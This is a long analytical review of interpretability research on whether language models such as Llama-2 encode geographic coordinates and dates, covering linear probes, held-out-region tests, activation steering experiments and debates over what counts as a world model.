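The longitude scores are hard to interpret because longitude is a circle. With the Americas left out, the training places lie between about 20° west and 180° east. Suppose they were spread evenly along this arc and the model represented longitude as a perfect circle. The best linear probe would then put a place at 90° west near 67° east, an error of 157°. The median error for the Americas with Llama-2-7B was 152.5°. Always guessing the average longitude of the other continents would do about as badly, so we can't tell from this error whether the model has a perfect globe or no useful information. Three-dimensional labels would make the test fairer. *There is a globe in your LLM* used such labels, but only with a random split.

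Latitude has no such jump, which makes it the better test.

| Continent left out | Median latitude error, Llama-2-7B | Median longitude error, Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | 19.5° | 16.9° |
| Americas | 26.6° | 152.5° |
| Asia | 6.5° | 70.3° |
| Europe | 34.4° | 23.6° |
| Oceania | 54.4° | 147.8° |
| None (random split) | 3° | 8° |

The small latitude error for Asia is not very impressive, because many Asian places lie near the average latitude of the other continents. The error for Europe is the strongest evidence against the idea that the probe reads latitude from a direction that works the same way on every continent. The training set still includes Canada, the northern United States, Japan and Central Asia, so the probe was trained on many places as far north as most of Europe and hardly needs to extrapolate. With such a direction, it should put European places at roughly the right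 latitude, but it misses by 34°, which probably puts many of them in the tropics.

Language may be part of the reason, since most places outside Europe with Spanish, Portuguese or French names are in Latin America and Africa. A probe trained without Spain or France could learn to associate such names with the south. The model may still have a general direction for latitude, with the regression using these associations instead. But the result is evidence that the probe's high score on random splits did not come mainly from reading such a direction.

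### Why the two tests give different impressions

Gurnee and Tegmark's table suggests that accuracy falls moderately on unseen places and periods, while Barenholtz's R² suggests that it collapses. The size of the held-out blocks explains much of the difference. An unseen country usually has neighbours in the training set that share its language, climate or history, and an unseen century lies between two others. An unseen continent has far fewer such neighbours, and each of Barenholtz's periods covers at least two centuries.

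The measures also weight errors differently. A miss of several thousand kilometres adds little to proximity error where few predictions fall, but R² squares each error in degrees, so the longitude errors across the Americas and Oceania lower it greatly. Gurnee and Tegmark's average, unlike Barenholtz's R², also gives Malta the same weight as the United States.

Proximity error and R² give different impressions of a probe, and comparing the first with 0.5 and the second with 0 widens the difference. A constant guess can score better than 0.5 on proximity error, so almost any probe looks good by comparison. When whole blocks are held out of training, a constant guess scores well below 0 on R², so even a partly successful probe can look like a failure.

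Model size probably matters less. Barenholtz tested nothing larger than Llama-2-7B and acknowledges that larger models might generalise better. In Gurnee and Tegmark's test, however, the error for unseen countries was almost the same with the 7B model (0.170) as with the 70B model (0.164).

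## Does the model use the dates and locations that a probe reads?

An accurate probe shows that the activations contain a date or location, but the later layers may not use it. Suppose two numbers in an activation both equal an album's release year, and the later layers use only the second. A probe that reads only the first number would recover every date exactly, but changing that number would not affect the model's output.

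A probe can also read a date from a model's representations even if the model never works one out. A model that represents "Abbey Road" as a Beatles album can use that information to predict song titles and the names of the band's members. A probe can turn the same information into a date because the Beatles released their albums between 1963 and 1970.

To test for use, researchers change the activation while the model runs and leave everything else alone:

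*h* ← *h* + α*v*

Here *v* is a direction, such as one found by a probe, and α sets how far to move along it. A small move changes the model's scores for possible next tokens by about α*Jv*, where *J* is a table of how strongly each score responds to each number in the activation. If *Jv* is close to zero, the output barely changes, however accurate the probe is. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) reports that linear probes often find such directions. Restricting the probes to directions that affect the output improved the median success of interventions by 17% to 118%, depending on the model, and lowered the probes' accuracy by only 3%. A failed intervention along a probe's direction is therefore weak evidence that the model ignores the date, since a slightly different direction might have worked.

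Changing a model's activations along a probe's direction can alter its answer even if the model doesn't normally use that direction, because a large enough change in any direction disrupts the model. A convincing experiment compares this change with random ones of the same size, or shows that the answer moves to a date the researcher chose in advance.

### Neurons that follow dates and places

Each neuron in a layer's small neural network roughly measures the activation along one direction, given by its input weights, and adds a multiple of another direction, given by its output weights, to the residual stream. Gurnee and Tegmark searched the Llama-2 models for neurons whose input or output weights point in nearly the same direction as a probe's weights. When they projected the activations for all the names onto the weights of the best-matching neurons, the results correlated with the true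 dates or coordinates for every type of entity.

"Language Models Represent Space and Time" calls neurons whose input weights match a probe's direction "very strong evidence" that the model has learned and uses the features, since the neurons got their weights from predicting text and not from labelled dates. Such a neuron shows that at least one part of the model reads the probe's direction, which a probe alone cannot show. But Llama-2-7B has about 350,000 neurons to search for a match, and later layers could still ignore what a matching neuron adds.

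Gurnee and Tegmark intervened on one time neuron in Llama-2-7B, number 3610 in layer 19, whose activation has a correlation of 0.77 with the release dates of artworks. They gave the model the title and creator of a song, a film or a book, followed by "was written in 19", so that the next token would supply the decade. They then set the neuron's activation to a series of values on every token and tracked the five most likely next tokens. In all three cases, changing the neuron could change the predicted decade. For comparison, they repeated this with nine other neurons in the layer.

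Three works are a small sample. Because the experiment fixed the neuron on every token, the neuron may have acted at the "19", just before the answer, rather than on the date stored at the title. The experiment shows that the neuron can influence which decade the model writes, but not that the model normally relies on it to recall a release date.

In a second experiment, they set one neuron at a time to zero while the model read Wikipedia articles about places and recent art and entertainment. They listed the ten passages where the loss rose the most. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct next token.

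| Neuron | Subject of most of the ten passages | Largest rise in loss |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 20, number 7573 | Climate | 2.11 |
| Layer 20, number 7423 | Europe | 1.97 |
| Layer 18, number 9387 | Songs and albums, mainly from the early 1990s | 2.25 |
| Layer 19, number 3610 | Songs, albums and films | 1.08 |

A rise of 1.97 means the correct token became about seven times less likely. This happened to "Europe" in a sentence calling Mount Etna one of the tallest active volcanoes there. For neuron 3610, the next token was a digit of a year in only two of the ten passages, and the start of a title in most of the others. This suggests the model may use dates to predict other things as well as to state them, such as which album a single came from.

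The evidence is thin, however, because it covers only the ten passages for each neuron where zeroing that neuron raised the loss most, with no average loss and no comparison with zeroing other neurons. It is also weaker for coordinates than for dates. A neuron that matters for text about Europe could respond to Europe rather than to coordinates, and a model can describe a tropical climate by recognising the country, without using its coordinates.

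### Moving a city

Chen and colleagues tried to change the locations represented in DeBERTa-v2 and GPT-Neo, two models with fewer than 2 billion parameters. They moved a city's activation in small steps that brought the probe's reading closer to the city's true coordinates, and also in the opposite direction. In their first experiment, a separately trained classifier predicted the city's country from the model's last layer. Its accuracy rose as the probe's reading improved, fell as the reading got worse, and did not change when they added random noise.

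Chen and colleagues also moved Tokyo's activation until the probe read the coordinates of Buenos Aires. The classifier's scores rose for Argentina, Brazil and other South American countries and fell for Japan, China and South Korea, though Japan still had the highest score. On a map, the changes shifted from east to west, which they take as evidence of an internal model of space.

A model with no coordinates at all would give the same result. Take again the extreme case of one yes-or-no feature per country, and consider longitude alone, with the average longitude at zero. The probe's weight on each feature is then the longitude of that country, about −64 for Argentina and 138 for Japan. The smallest change that moves the reading from 138 to −64 subtracts *t* times each country's weight from its feature, where

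*t* = (138 + 64) / Σ(longitude²)

With 100 countries, as in Chen's data, and a typical longitude of 60° from the average, the sum is about 360,000 and *t* is about 0.00056. Argentina's feature rises from 0 to 0.04, and Japan's falls from 1 to 0.92. The features of all western countries rise slightly, those of all eastern countries fall slightly, and Japan's remains the largest. Chen and colleagues observed this pattern, so their map can't be used to distinguish coordinates from country membership.

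Their second experiment tested GPT-Neo's own predictions. The prompt named a city and its district and continued "is located in the country of". They changed the layer 12 activation at the last token of the name, then had the model predict the next word. Accuracy rose by 0.0018 after 80 steps toward the true coordinates and fell by about 0.5, to nearly zero, after 80 steps away from them.

The fall in accuracy of 0.5, to nearly zero, means that the model started out right for only about half of the cities. It therefore had plenty of room to improve, although Chen and colleagues suggest that the gain was so small because the model was already close to the best it could do. Correcting the probe's reading fixed roughly one city in 550. If the model worked out the country from the coordinates that the probe reads, better coordinates should have helped more, unless the probe's readings for those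 cities were already nearly right.

The large fall is also less informative than it looks, because steps away from the target can move the activation much further than steps toward it. With squared error, suppose each step toward the target cuts the probe's error by 5%. After 80 steps, less than 2% of the error is left, and the activation has moved only as far as the correction required. Each step away from the target increases the error by 5%, so after 80 steps it is about 50 times as large. A miss of 10° becomes 500°, which corresponds to no place on Earth. Such a push could ruin the prediction whether or not the model uses coordinates, and Chen and colleagues report no random push of the same size for this experiment.

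*Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025), a philosophy paper, makes the related objection that Chen and colleagues changed only how well the activations matched the real map. To show that the model relies on this match, they would also have to change a rival structure, such as which place names occur together in text, and compare the effects. Country names are one plausible rival, since Barenholtz found that a coordinate probe on GloVe, a set of static word embeddings, became less accurate when he removed the directions associated with them.

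### Moving a birth year

The evidence is better for dates. Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*, used a regression to find a handful of directions that predict the birth years a model states when asked. They then shifted activations along one direction at a time, around 30% of the way through the model, on the last token of the person's name and up to three tokens next to it. The table shows Llama-2-13B's answers for the birth year of the philosopher Karl Popper, who was born in 1902. A shift of strength 0 leaves the activations unchanged.

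| Strength | First direction | Fifth direction |
|---|---|---|
| −1.0 | 1815 | 1880 |
| −0.5 | 1619 | 1882 |
| −0.1 | 1887 | 1882 |
| 0 | 1902 | 1902 |
| 0.3 | 1929 | 1929 |
| 0.5 | 1932 | 1964 |
| 1.0 | 1941 | 2012 |

The answers move in the expected direction, but in jumps. One small step back lowers the birth year the model gives for Popper by 15 or 20 years. Along the first direction, a moderate shift changes the year to 1619, but a stronger one gives 1815. The first direction predicts birth years best, but the fifth changes them more consistently. The Spearman correlation between the strength of the shift and the stated year is 0.91 for the first direction and 0.98 for the fifth.

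Across 100 people who were not used to find the directions, the correlation between the strength of the push and the year the model gave averaged 0.84. Stronger pushes therefore usually led to later years, but not necessarily the intended ones.

Shifting Llama-2-13B's activations along the birth-year direction also changed the stated year of death, with a correlation of 0.68. Some of this is expected, since people born later usually die later. But across all combinations of properties, including populations and elevations, Heinzerling and Inui found an average correlation of 0.58 for properties they had not meant to change, compared with 0.85 for those they had. In Llama-2-7B the two averages were 0.53 and 0.65, so the edits were hardly specific to the intended property. The researchers suggest that the smaller model may use shared directions for small and large numbers in general, with the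 question determining whether it outputs a year or a height. Some of the effect on birth years could therefore come from a push toward larger numbers.

They also applied the method to coordinates. For longitude, the correlation was only 0.55, about the same as the average side effect. The jump in longitude at the 180° meridian may partly explain this.

El-Shangiti, Hiraoka and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Numerical Reasoning*, tested whether such directions affect answers that are not numbers. They asked Llama-3-8B-Instruct questions such as "Was Cristiano born before Messi?" and shifted the activation at the last token of the second name along the direction from the regression. For birth and death years, this switched many more answers between yes and no than a shift in a random direction did. The result for birth years also held in Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B.

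The advantage over a random direction was much smaller for latitude, which was tested with questions about which of two places is farther north. This was true even though the regression predicted latitude well, with an R² above 0.8, as it did for birth and death years.

El-Shangiti and colleagues point out that the model could hardly answer the latitude questions. With the best of ten wordings, it got 56% of them right, compared with about 75% of the questions about years. If the model doesn't compare latitudes, an intervention can't reveal how it uses latitude to compare places. But low accuracy may not fully explain the latitude result, because Qwen2.5-7B got at most 58% of the birth questions right and the intervention still worked on them.

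Their measure counts any switch in the answer, including one in the wrong direction. Moving the second person's birth year later should change a "no" to a "yes" and leave a "yes" unchanged. Counting these two cases separately would have been a stricter test.

### Moving a release date

Modell tried to steer Llama-2-7B towards particular release years. He used the Manifold Probe to fit a curve φ(*z*) through the model's activations, with a point for every release date *z*. He then chose 1,400 songs, films and books that he had not used to fit the curve, 200 from each decade. For each work, he prompted the model for the release date and added 100 × φ(*z*) to the activation at the last token of the title. He did this for 70 target years *z* at each of the 32 layers, a total of 2,240 interventions per work.

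He measured the probability that the model completed the prompt with a year within two years of the target. If the model spread its answers evenly over the 70 years, this five-year window would get about 7%. Intervening in the earlier layers raised the probability well above its level without intervention, with peaks at layers 8 and 14, depending on the decade of the work. The probability fell sharply for interventions after layer 15 and was back at its original level by layer 20.

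Modell describes the interventions as having "some success". His plot of the model's answers for each target year has a dark diagonal, so the most likely answers follow the target. However, the shading reaches its maximum at a probability of 0.1 for a single year, so the darkest parts could represent any probability from 10% upward. The result also depends strongly on the target. Steering toward the 1950s often stopped the model from answering with a year, while steering toward other decades hardly changed how often it gave one.

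The diagonal is the best evidence so far that a model uses a date that a probe can read. General disruption or a push toward larger numbers would not make the model favour 1974 when the target is 1974 and 1991 when the target is 1991, unless the size of the push happened to match the target date.

The multiplier of 100 is a reason for caution. Modell defines φ(*z*) as roughly the average difference between the activations for works from year *z* and those for all works. Adding it once would change the activation by a natural amount, but adding it 100 times could obscure much of the activation's information about the work. The experiment shows that the later layers can read a date from this curve, but not how much they rely on it at its normal strength.

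Probes read release dates from Llama-2-7B about as well in the later layers as in the middle ones, but changing the date at the title in the later layers has no effect on the model's answer to this prompt. By layer 20, the model has probably already copied the information it needs from the title to the tokens after it, where it produces the answer.

Other experiments on entities found effects at similar depths. El-Shangiti and colleagues found them only in roughly the first half of the layers. Heinzerling and Inui found that edits to birth years in Llama-2-7B worked best between 20% and 40% of the way through the layers, and *Pretty Linear Liars* chose layer 8 of the same model. The time neuron is deeper, in layer 19, which makes it more likely that Gurnee and Tegmark changed the decade by acting on the tokens after the title.

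### Years written in the prompt

Two studies from 2026 intervened on years that appear in the text, which the model does not have to recall. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) gave OLMo2-7B prompts such as "In 1960 there", where the next word is usually "was" for a past year and "will" for a future one. They found a single direction at the last token of the year that controls the tense. When they replaced the activation's value along this direction with the value from a prompt about another year, the predicted verb changed to fit that other year. One direction is enough to separate past from future, so this doesn't show that the model uses the exact year.

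Govindan, Pagnucco and Song (2026), in *Identifying Temporal Features within Transcoders for Time Sensitive Factual Recall*, looked for features in Gemma 2 2B that respond to years in questions about facts that change, such as who holds an office. Reversing 31 features that respond to any year lowered the score on questions about 2020 from 0.91 to 0.38, while reversing 31 arbitrary features lowered it to 0.74. They also tried to make the model answer for 2020 when the question did not name a year. Amplifying about 40 features for 2020 raised the score from 0.07 to 0.18, while naming 2020 in the question gave 0.35. It seems easier to stop a model from using the year than to make it use a different one.

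### Why the case for coordinates is weaker

Researchers have made models state chosen release dates and change their answers about who was born first, but they have no comparable result for places. Modell used the same method to fit a curve to dates and a curved sheet to American locations, but steered only the dates. Gurnee and Tegmark silenced space neurons but did not try to change the location that a model represents for a place. Heinzerling and Inui, and El-Shangiti and colleagues, did intervene on longitude and latitude, but the effects were weak.

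Newer work on space has mostly concerned the positions of objects relative to each other. *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (2025) steered these positions, and the model gave the intended answer in all 100 cases each for "above" and "below", but in only 5 of 100 for "behind". The positions come from the prompt, so the result does not show whether a model recalls and uses the location of a place such as Tokyo.

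Part of the gap may arise because models have to produce years more often than latitudes. Texts state years much more often, and the country or region is enough to answer most questions about a city. A model could therefore represent latitude accurately enough for a probe to read it but have little use for the number.

A better test would move a place within its country. If researchers shifted the activation for Lyon toward the coordinates of Bordeaux, the country would stay the same, but the nearest coast would change from the Mediterranean to the Atlantic. A model that uses the coordinates should change its answer about the coast but not its answer about the country. The test would also need to control for associations with Bordeaux itself, for example by shifting the activation toward countryside near the Atlantic that has no well-known town.

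## Do these findings show a model of the world?

Gurnee and Tegmark weakened their claim between the first version of their paper and the ICLR version. In the first version, from October 2023, they presented a choice between superficial statistics and a world model, and in the abstract they favoured "literal world models". In the ICLR version, they conclude that language models "possess basic ingredients of a world model". They add that representations of space and time alone are not a dynamic causal world model, although a more complete model would need them.

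The strength of the weaker claim depends on what "world model" means. Researchers use the term for a structure that mirrors the world's layout, for such a structure that the system also uses in its computations, and for a model that predicts the consequences of actions.

### What the term can mean

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, start from the idea of mirroring and write it as an equation:

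*g*(*f*(α(*w*))) = φ(*w*)

Here *w* is the state of the world, α is the process that turns it into text, *f* is the network up to the chosen layer, *g* is the probe, and φ gives the property of interest. For a place, the left side of the equation is the probe's estimate of its position and the right side is its true position. Li and colleagues require *g* and φ to be simple and the equation to hold approximately. An accurate linear probe meets this standard almost by definition, so they add further conditions.

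They call a world model "learned" only if no equally simple function of the input gives the same result. They give Gurnee and Tegmark's finding as an example of a model that researchers have not yet shown to be learned, because word co-occurrence counts already contain a rough linear picture of geography. This objection applies more to the training text than to the input, which for Llama-2 is the tokens of a name. Garg's regressions on the spelling of the names explain much less of the variance than the probes do. The model's layers therefore add a good deal to the input, even if a much simpler method could have extracted similar information from the training text.

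Li and colleagues also want the world model to be "emergent", meaning that it can't be computed by a simple function of the network's output either. This condition is hard to apply to a language model, which outputs a score for every token in its vocabulary. Each score is a weighted sum of the numbers in the final activation. Llama-2 has more scores than numbers in that activation, so a linear probe on the scores could probably recover most of what a probe on the last layer can.

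A stronger sense of "world model" requires the network to use the structure that the probes find. Philosophers set a similar requirement for representation. In *Representation in large language models*, Yetman (2025) proposes four conditions that are together sufficient for an internal state to represent a feature: the state carries information about the feature, the system can exploit that information, doing so enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state plays a part in the mechanism behind that behaviour. A map of Toronto carries information about the streets, but someone who uses it only to soak up spilled milk does not exploit that information.

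Release dates in Llama-2-7B come fairly close to meeting these conditions, since Modell could steer the model's answers. But this result may not be robust, because his interventions were very large and had uneven effects. Latitude and longitude clearly meet only the first condition.

The most demanding sense of "world model" comes from research on planning. Quanta Magazine compares a world model to a computational snow globe that an AI system uses to evaluate decisions before it acts. For places, this could mean working out where a traveller would be after driving 300 km north from Lyon. None of the probing experiments on Llama-2 tests anything like this. Gurnee and Tegmark leave this sense aside, as do Li and colleagues.

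### Cities in the Atlantic

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of language models, attacked the first version of the paper in his newsletter. He accepted the results but argued that a correlation with location is "no substitute for a map". His evidence included the paper's own world map, which puts many North American cities far out in the Atlantic. He wrote that no competent person would think there were cities there.

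These errors are at least partly the probe's. A regression with imperfect information pulls its predictions toward the mean, and on average it keeps only a fraction R² of each place's distance from the mean. The average longitude in the world dataset is roughly 10° east, judging by Barenholtz's counts for each continent. With an R² of 0.91, a place at New York's longitude, 74° west, lands on average at

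10 + 0.91 × (−74 − 10) ≈ −66

or 66° west, about 640 km out to sea. The typical (root-mean-square) error in longitude is around 24°, which scatters some places much farther. Part of this scatter may come from the model, which presumably has little information about obscure towns. But a dot in the Atlantic is not evidence that the model would place the city there if someone asked.

Ernest Davis, Marcus's co-author on *Rebooting AI*, made a better objection. He proposed taking a city that the probe misplaces and asking the model how far it is from a city that the probe places correctly. If the answer doesn't match the distance between the probe's positions, Davis argued, the model isn't using those positions. He was willing to bet heavily that the answer would not match.

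This objection concerns the model's use of location, but in the test he proposed, a mismatch between the model's distances and the probe's map could mean either that the model does not use its internal positions or that the probe decoded them incorrectly. A match would be more informative. If the model's distances tended to be wrong in the same direction as the probe's map, that would suggest that both depend on the same information.

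Davis also pointed out that the paper treats longitude as a line from −180° to 180°, without indicating that the ends meet. This is a fault in the labels and the regression, not necessarily in the model. The three-dimensional labels in *There is a globe in your LLM* avoid it.

Marcus's complaint that the result was not new is mostly fair for places, where earlier researchers had found similar maps with much simpler methods, but it is irrelevant to whether the maps are world models. He sets a far stricter standard for a world model in *Generative AI's crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models*, where his example is a video game whose software keeps explicit records of where each character is and what it is carrying. No probing result could meet that standard, because a probe measures what researchers can extract from activations, and Marcus wants a record that the system itself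 can consult and update.

### Asking models about distance, direction and order

Researchers have since tested models on questions like Davis's. *GPSBench* includes questions about how far Tokyo is from Sydney and whether Portland is north or south of Toronto. But correct answers are hard to interpret, because a model that reasons in writing can recall both cities' coordinates as text and apply a distance formula, without using any of the information that a probe reads from its activations at the city names.

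Gurnee and Tegmark reported that in preliminary experiments their models struggled to answer basic questions about spatial and temporal relations without reasoning in several steps. This supports Davis, because a model that could read relations directly from an internal map should not need those steps.

A blogger writing as henry tried a different test in *how does a blind model see the earth*, giving models the coordinates of points spread evenly over the globe and asking whether each was on land or water. He then mapped the probability of "Land" at each point. Willison (2025) considers the map from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash one of the better ones. Smaller models' maps showed large smooth blobs of land instead of spikes around well-known cities, which suggests that these models generalise from coordinates they have seen to nearby ones.

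A model could produce such a map by remembering coordinates from texts about towns and answering "Land" near them. Chu and colleagues separated memory from generalisation by leaving whole regions of Los Angeles and London out of extra training. Models that received coordinates as text best reproduced descriptions of places from the training data, but in the missing regions they did worse than models that received each location as a continuous vector. Written coordinates seem to work partly as labels for individual places, and learning many such labels doesn't by itself produce a map.

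In *Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Understand Chronology?*, Wongchamcharoen and Glasserman (2025) asked models to put events already in their knowledge in chronological order. As the lists got longer, the share of perfectly ordered lists fell sharply, while the rank correlation with the true order stayed high. They conclude that most models preserve local order but have difficulty maintaining one consistent timeline.

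That conclusion goes further than these two results require, because a model with a single timeline of slightly wrong dates would produce the same pattern. Suppose such a model puts each neighbouring pair in a list in the right order 95% of the time. If the errors are independent, it orders a list of 5 events perfectly with probability 0.95⁴, or 81%. The probability falls to 38% for 20 events and 8% for 50.

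OpenAI's GPT-5 made no ordering errors on lists of any length at medium or high reasoning effort, but at lower settings it was less accurate on longer lists. So at least one model could produce a consistent timeline by late 2025. It may have done so by writing out the dates and sorting them, which would show that it can recall dates but not that it stores events along a line.

### Board games and street maps

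The case for a world model is stronger in small networks trained on a closed world. The best-known example is the Othello model, which was trained on lists of moves, with no board or rules. Yetman reports that 99.99% of its moves were legal. A version trained without a quarter of the possible games still reached 99.98%, which memorised sequences could hardly explain.

Researchers then edited the Othello board state in the model's activations, and the model chose moves that were legal on the edited board, even when no legal game could have reached that position. This test is possible because the board determines which moves are legal, so every edit has a correct result. An edit to Lyon's latitude usually has no such result, because the latitude rarely determines the next word of a text. However, Li and colleagues cite evidence that even the Othello model also relies on brittle rules of thumb.

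Keyon Vafa and colleagues studied a case closer to geography by training networks on taxi routes in Manhattan, each consisting of a start, a destination and a series of turns. They reconstructed the street map implied by the networks' outputs, found many impossible streets, and concluded that the networks had not come close to recovering the real map. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas reached a different conclusion in *World Modeling in Transformers* (2026) after examining the activations of the network trained on random routes.

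| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Identify the current intersection from the activations | At least 90% accuracy for 99.6% of intersections |
| Change the encoded position to another intersection | The next move suits the new position in 93% of cases, against 8% for edits with random intersections |
| Insert an intersection, then give the model a move | The signal for the correct next intersection grows most for 76.6% of streets |
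| Set the encoded direction to the destination | The taxi follows the chosen direction, with a median deviation of 18° |
| Read latitude and longitude with ridge regression | R² of 0.988 for both; no test of use |

The network's map therefore meets the requirement that the network use it. The test that inserts an intersection and a move is also relevant to the strictest sense of "model of the world", because the network's activations usually change to reflect where the move leads.

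Beckmann and colleagues traced the illegal turns to a weak signal for the current position, which lets the signals for other intersections interfere. Continually strengthening the correct signal raised legality in one test from 91.5% to 97.3%. A network can have an accurate map and still make illegal moves because its signal for the current position is weak. This undermines Marcus's inference that illegal chess moves by GPT models are a sign that they have no model of the board.

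The last row of the table is the closest match to Gurnee and Tegmark's result, and it is the only row without evidence of use. Beckmann and colleagues say they do not show that the network uses the coordinates. The signals shown to affect its moves identify individual intersections and the direction of the destination. The intersection signals are more like yes-or-no features for countries than a pair of coordinates. A working map can evidently consist of places and the links between them, and readable coordinates may be a by-product. But the direction signal presumably depends on where the intersection and the destination lie, so the coordinates may still matter.

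Even if researchers never find that Llama-2 uses latitude, the model could still have a usable map in another form, such as knowledge of which regions border each other. A probe for coordinates would be a poor way to find that kind of map.

Whether a map forms also depends on the training data. When Beckmann and colleagues examined a network of the same size trained on near-shortest routes, they could identify only 17.1% of intersections with at least 90% accuracy. Baumgartner, Burgess and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Maps in Language Models*, found a similar contrast on tiny grids whose squares had new random names each time. A network trained on random walks built a map as it processed each walk, and by layer 8 a linear probe recovered positions with an R² of about 0.93. From that layer on, the network could complete loops even after the researchers erased its activations for all the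 earlier directions. Networks trained to find shortest paths relied on those directions in every layer.

Gurnee and Tegmark wrote that predicting the next token is enough to learn "a literal map of the world", given enough data and a large enough model. The comparison between training routes suggests that having a map must also help the model predict its training data. Knowing coordinates may help only slightly in predicting ordinary text.

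### Do word statistics explain the map away?

Defenders of a world model can point out that one probe works for several types of entity and that interventions on dates change the language model's answers. For places, country features alone could explain why one probe works across types. The defenders' most interesting argument is that the map's origin in word statistics doesn't count against a world model. *LLMs and World Models, Part 1* quotes Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, who calls text "a projection of the world" from which a network learns a compressed and usable representation. Critics such as the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati instead attribute the success of language models to approximate retrieval from their training data.

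Karkada and colleagues' theory gives Sutskever's side some support. They prove that when a hidden variable controls the statistics, the geometry of word vectors can survive the removal of the most relevant co-occurrences, as it did for the months of the year. For cities, that variable would be location. If Lyon were on the Baltic, texts about it would be different, and so would a model's activations for its name. A statistical explanation of the map therefore describes how information about geography reaches the model. Superficial statistics and a world model are compatible explanations, although the first version of the paper presented them as alternatives.

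The statistics do raise a question about what the map represents. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* argues that a model may use the match between its activations and patterns in language, while the match with the world is a side effect. Suppose Poland moved its capital to Kraków, but most people kept writing "Warsaw". A model trained only to predict text would still predict it well by answering "Warsaw", although the answer would be false.

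Distinguishing a model of the world from a model of text about it requires cases where the text and the geography disagree. Gupta and colleagues' regression gave one such case when it placed Nauru near the Seychelles. A defender of the world-model view can reply that early mapmakers also copied mistakes from travellers' reports, but still produced maps. That reply is reasonable if a world model only has to match the world's layout, but it doesn't show that a language model uses the layout.

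*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) proposes a behavioural test that could help answer this question. Researchers give a model a small new task in which the answers depend only on the state of the supposed world model, and see how it generalises. For latitude, they could invent a tax that rises toward the poles, train the model on examples from Asia and the Americas, and ask about European cities. A model that organises places by latitude should extend the rule to Europe. One that relies on regional associations would probably go wrong there, as Barenholtz's probe did when its training data left out Europe.
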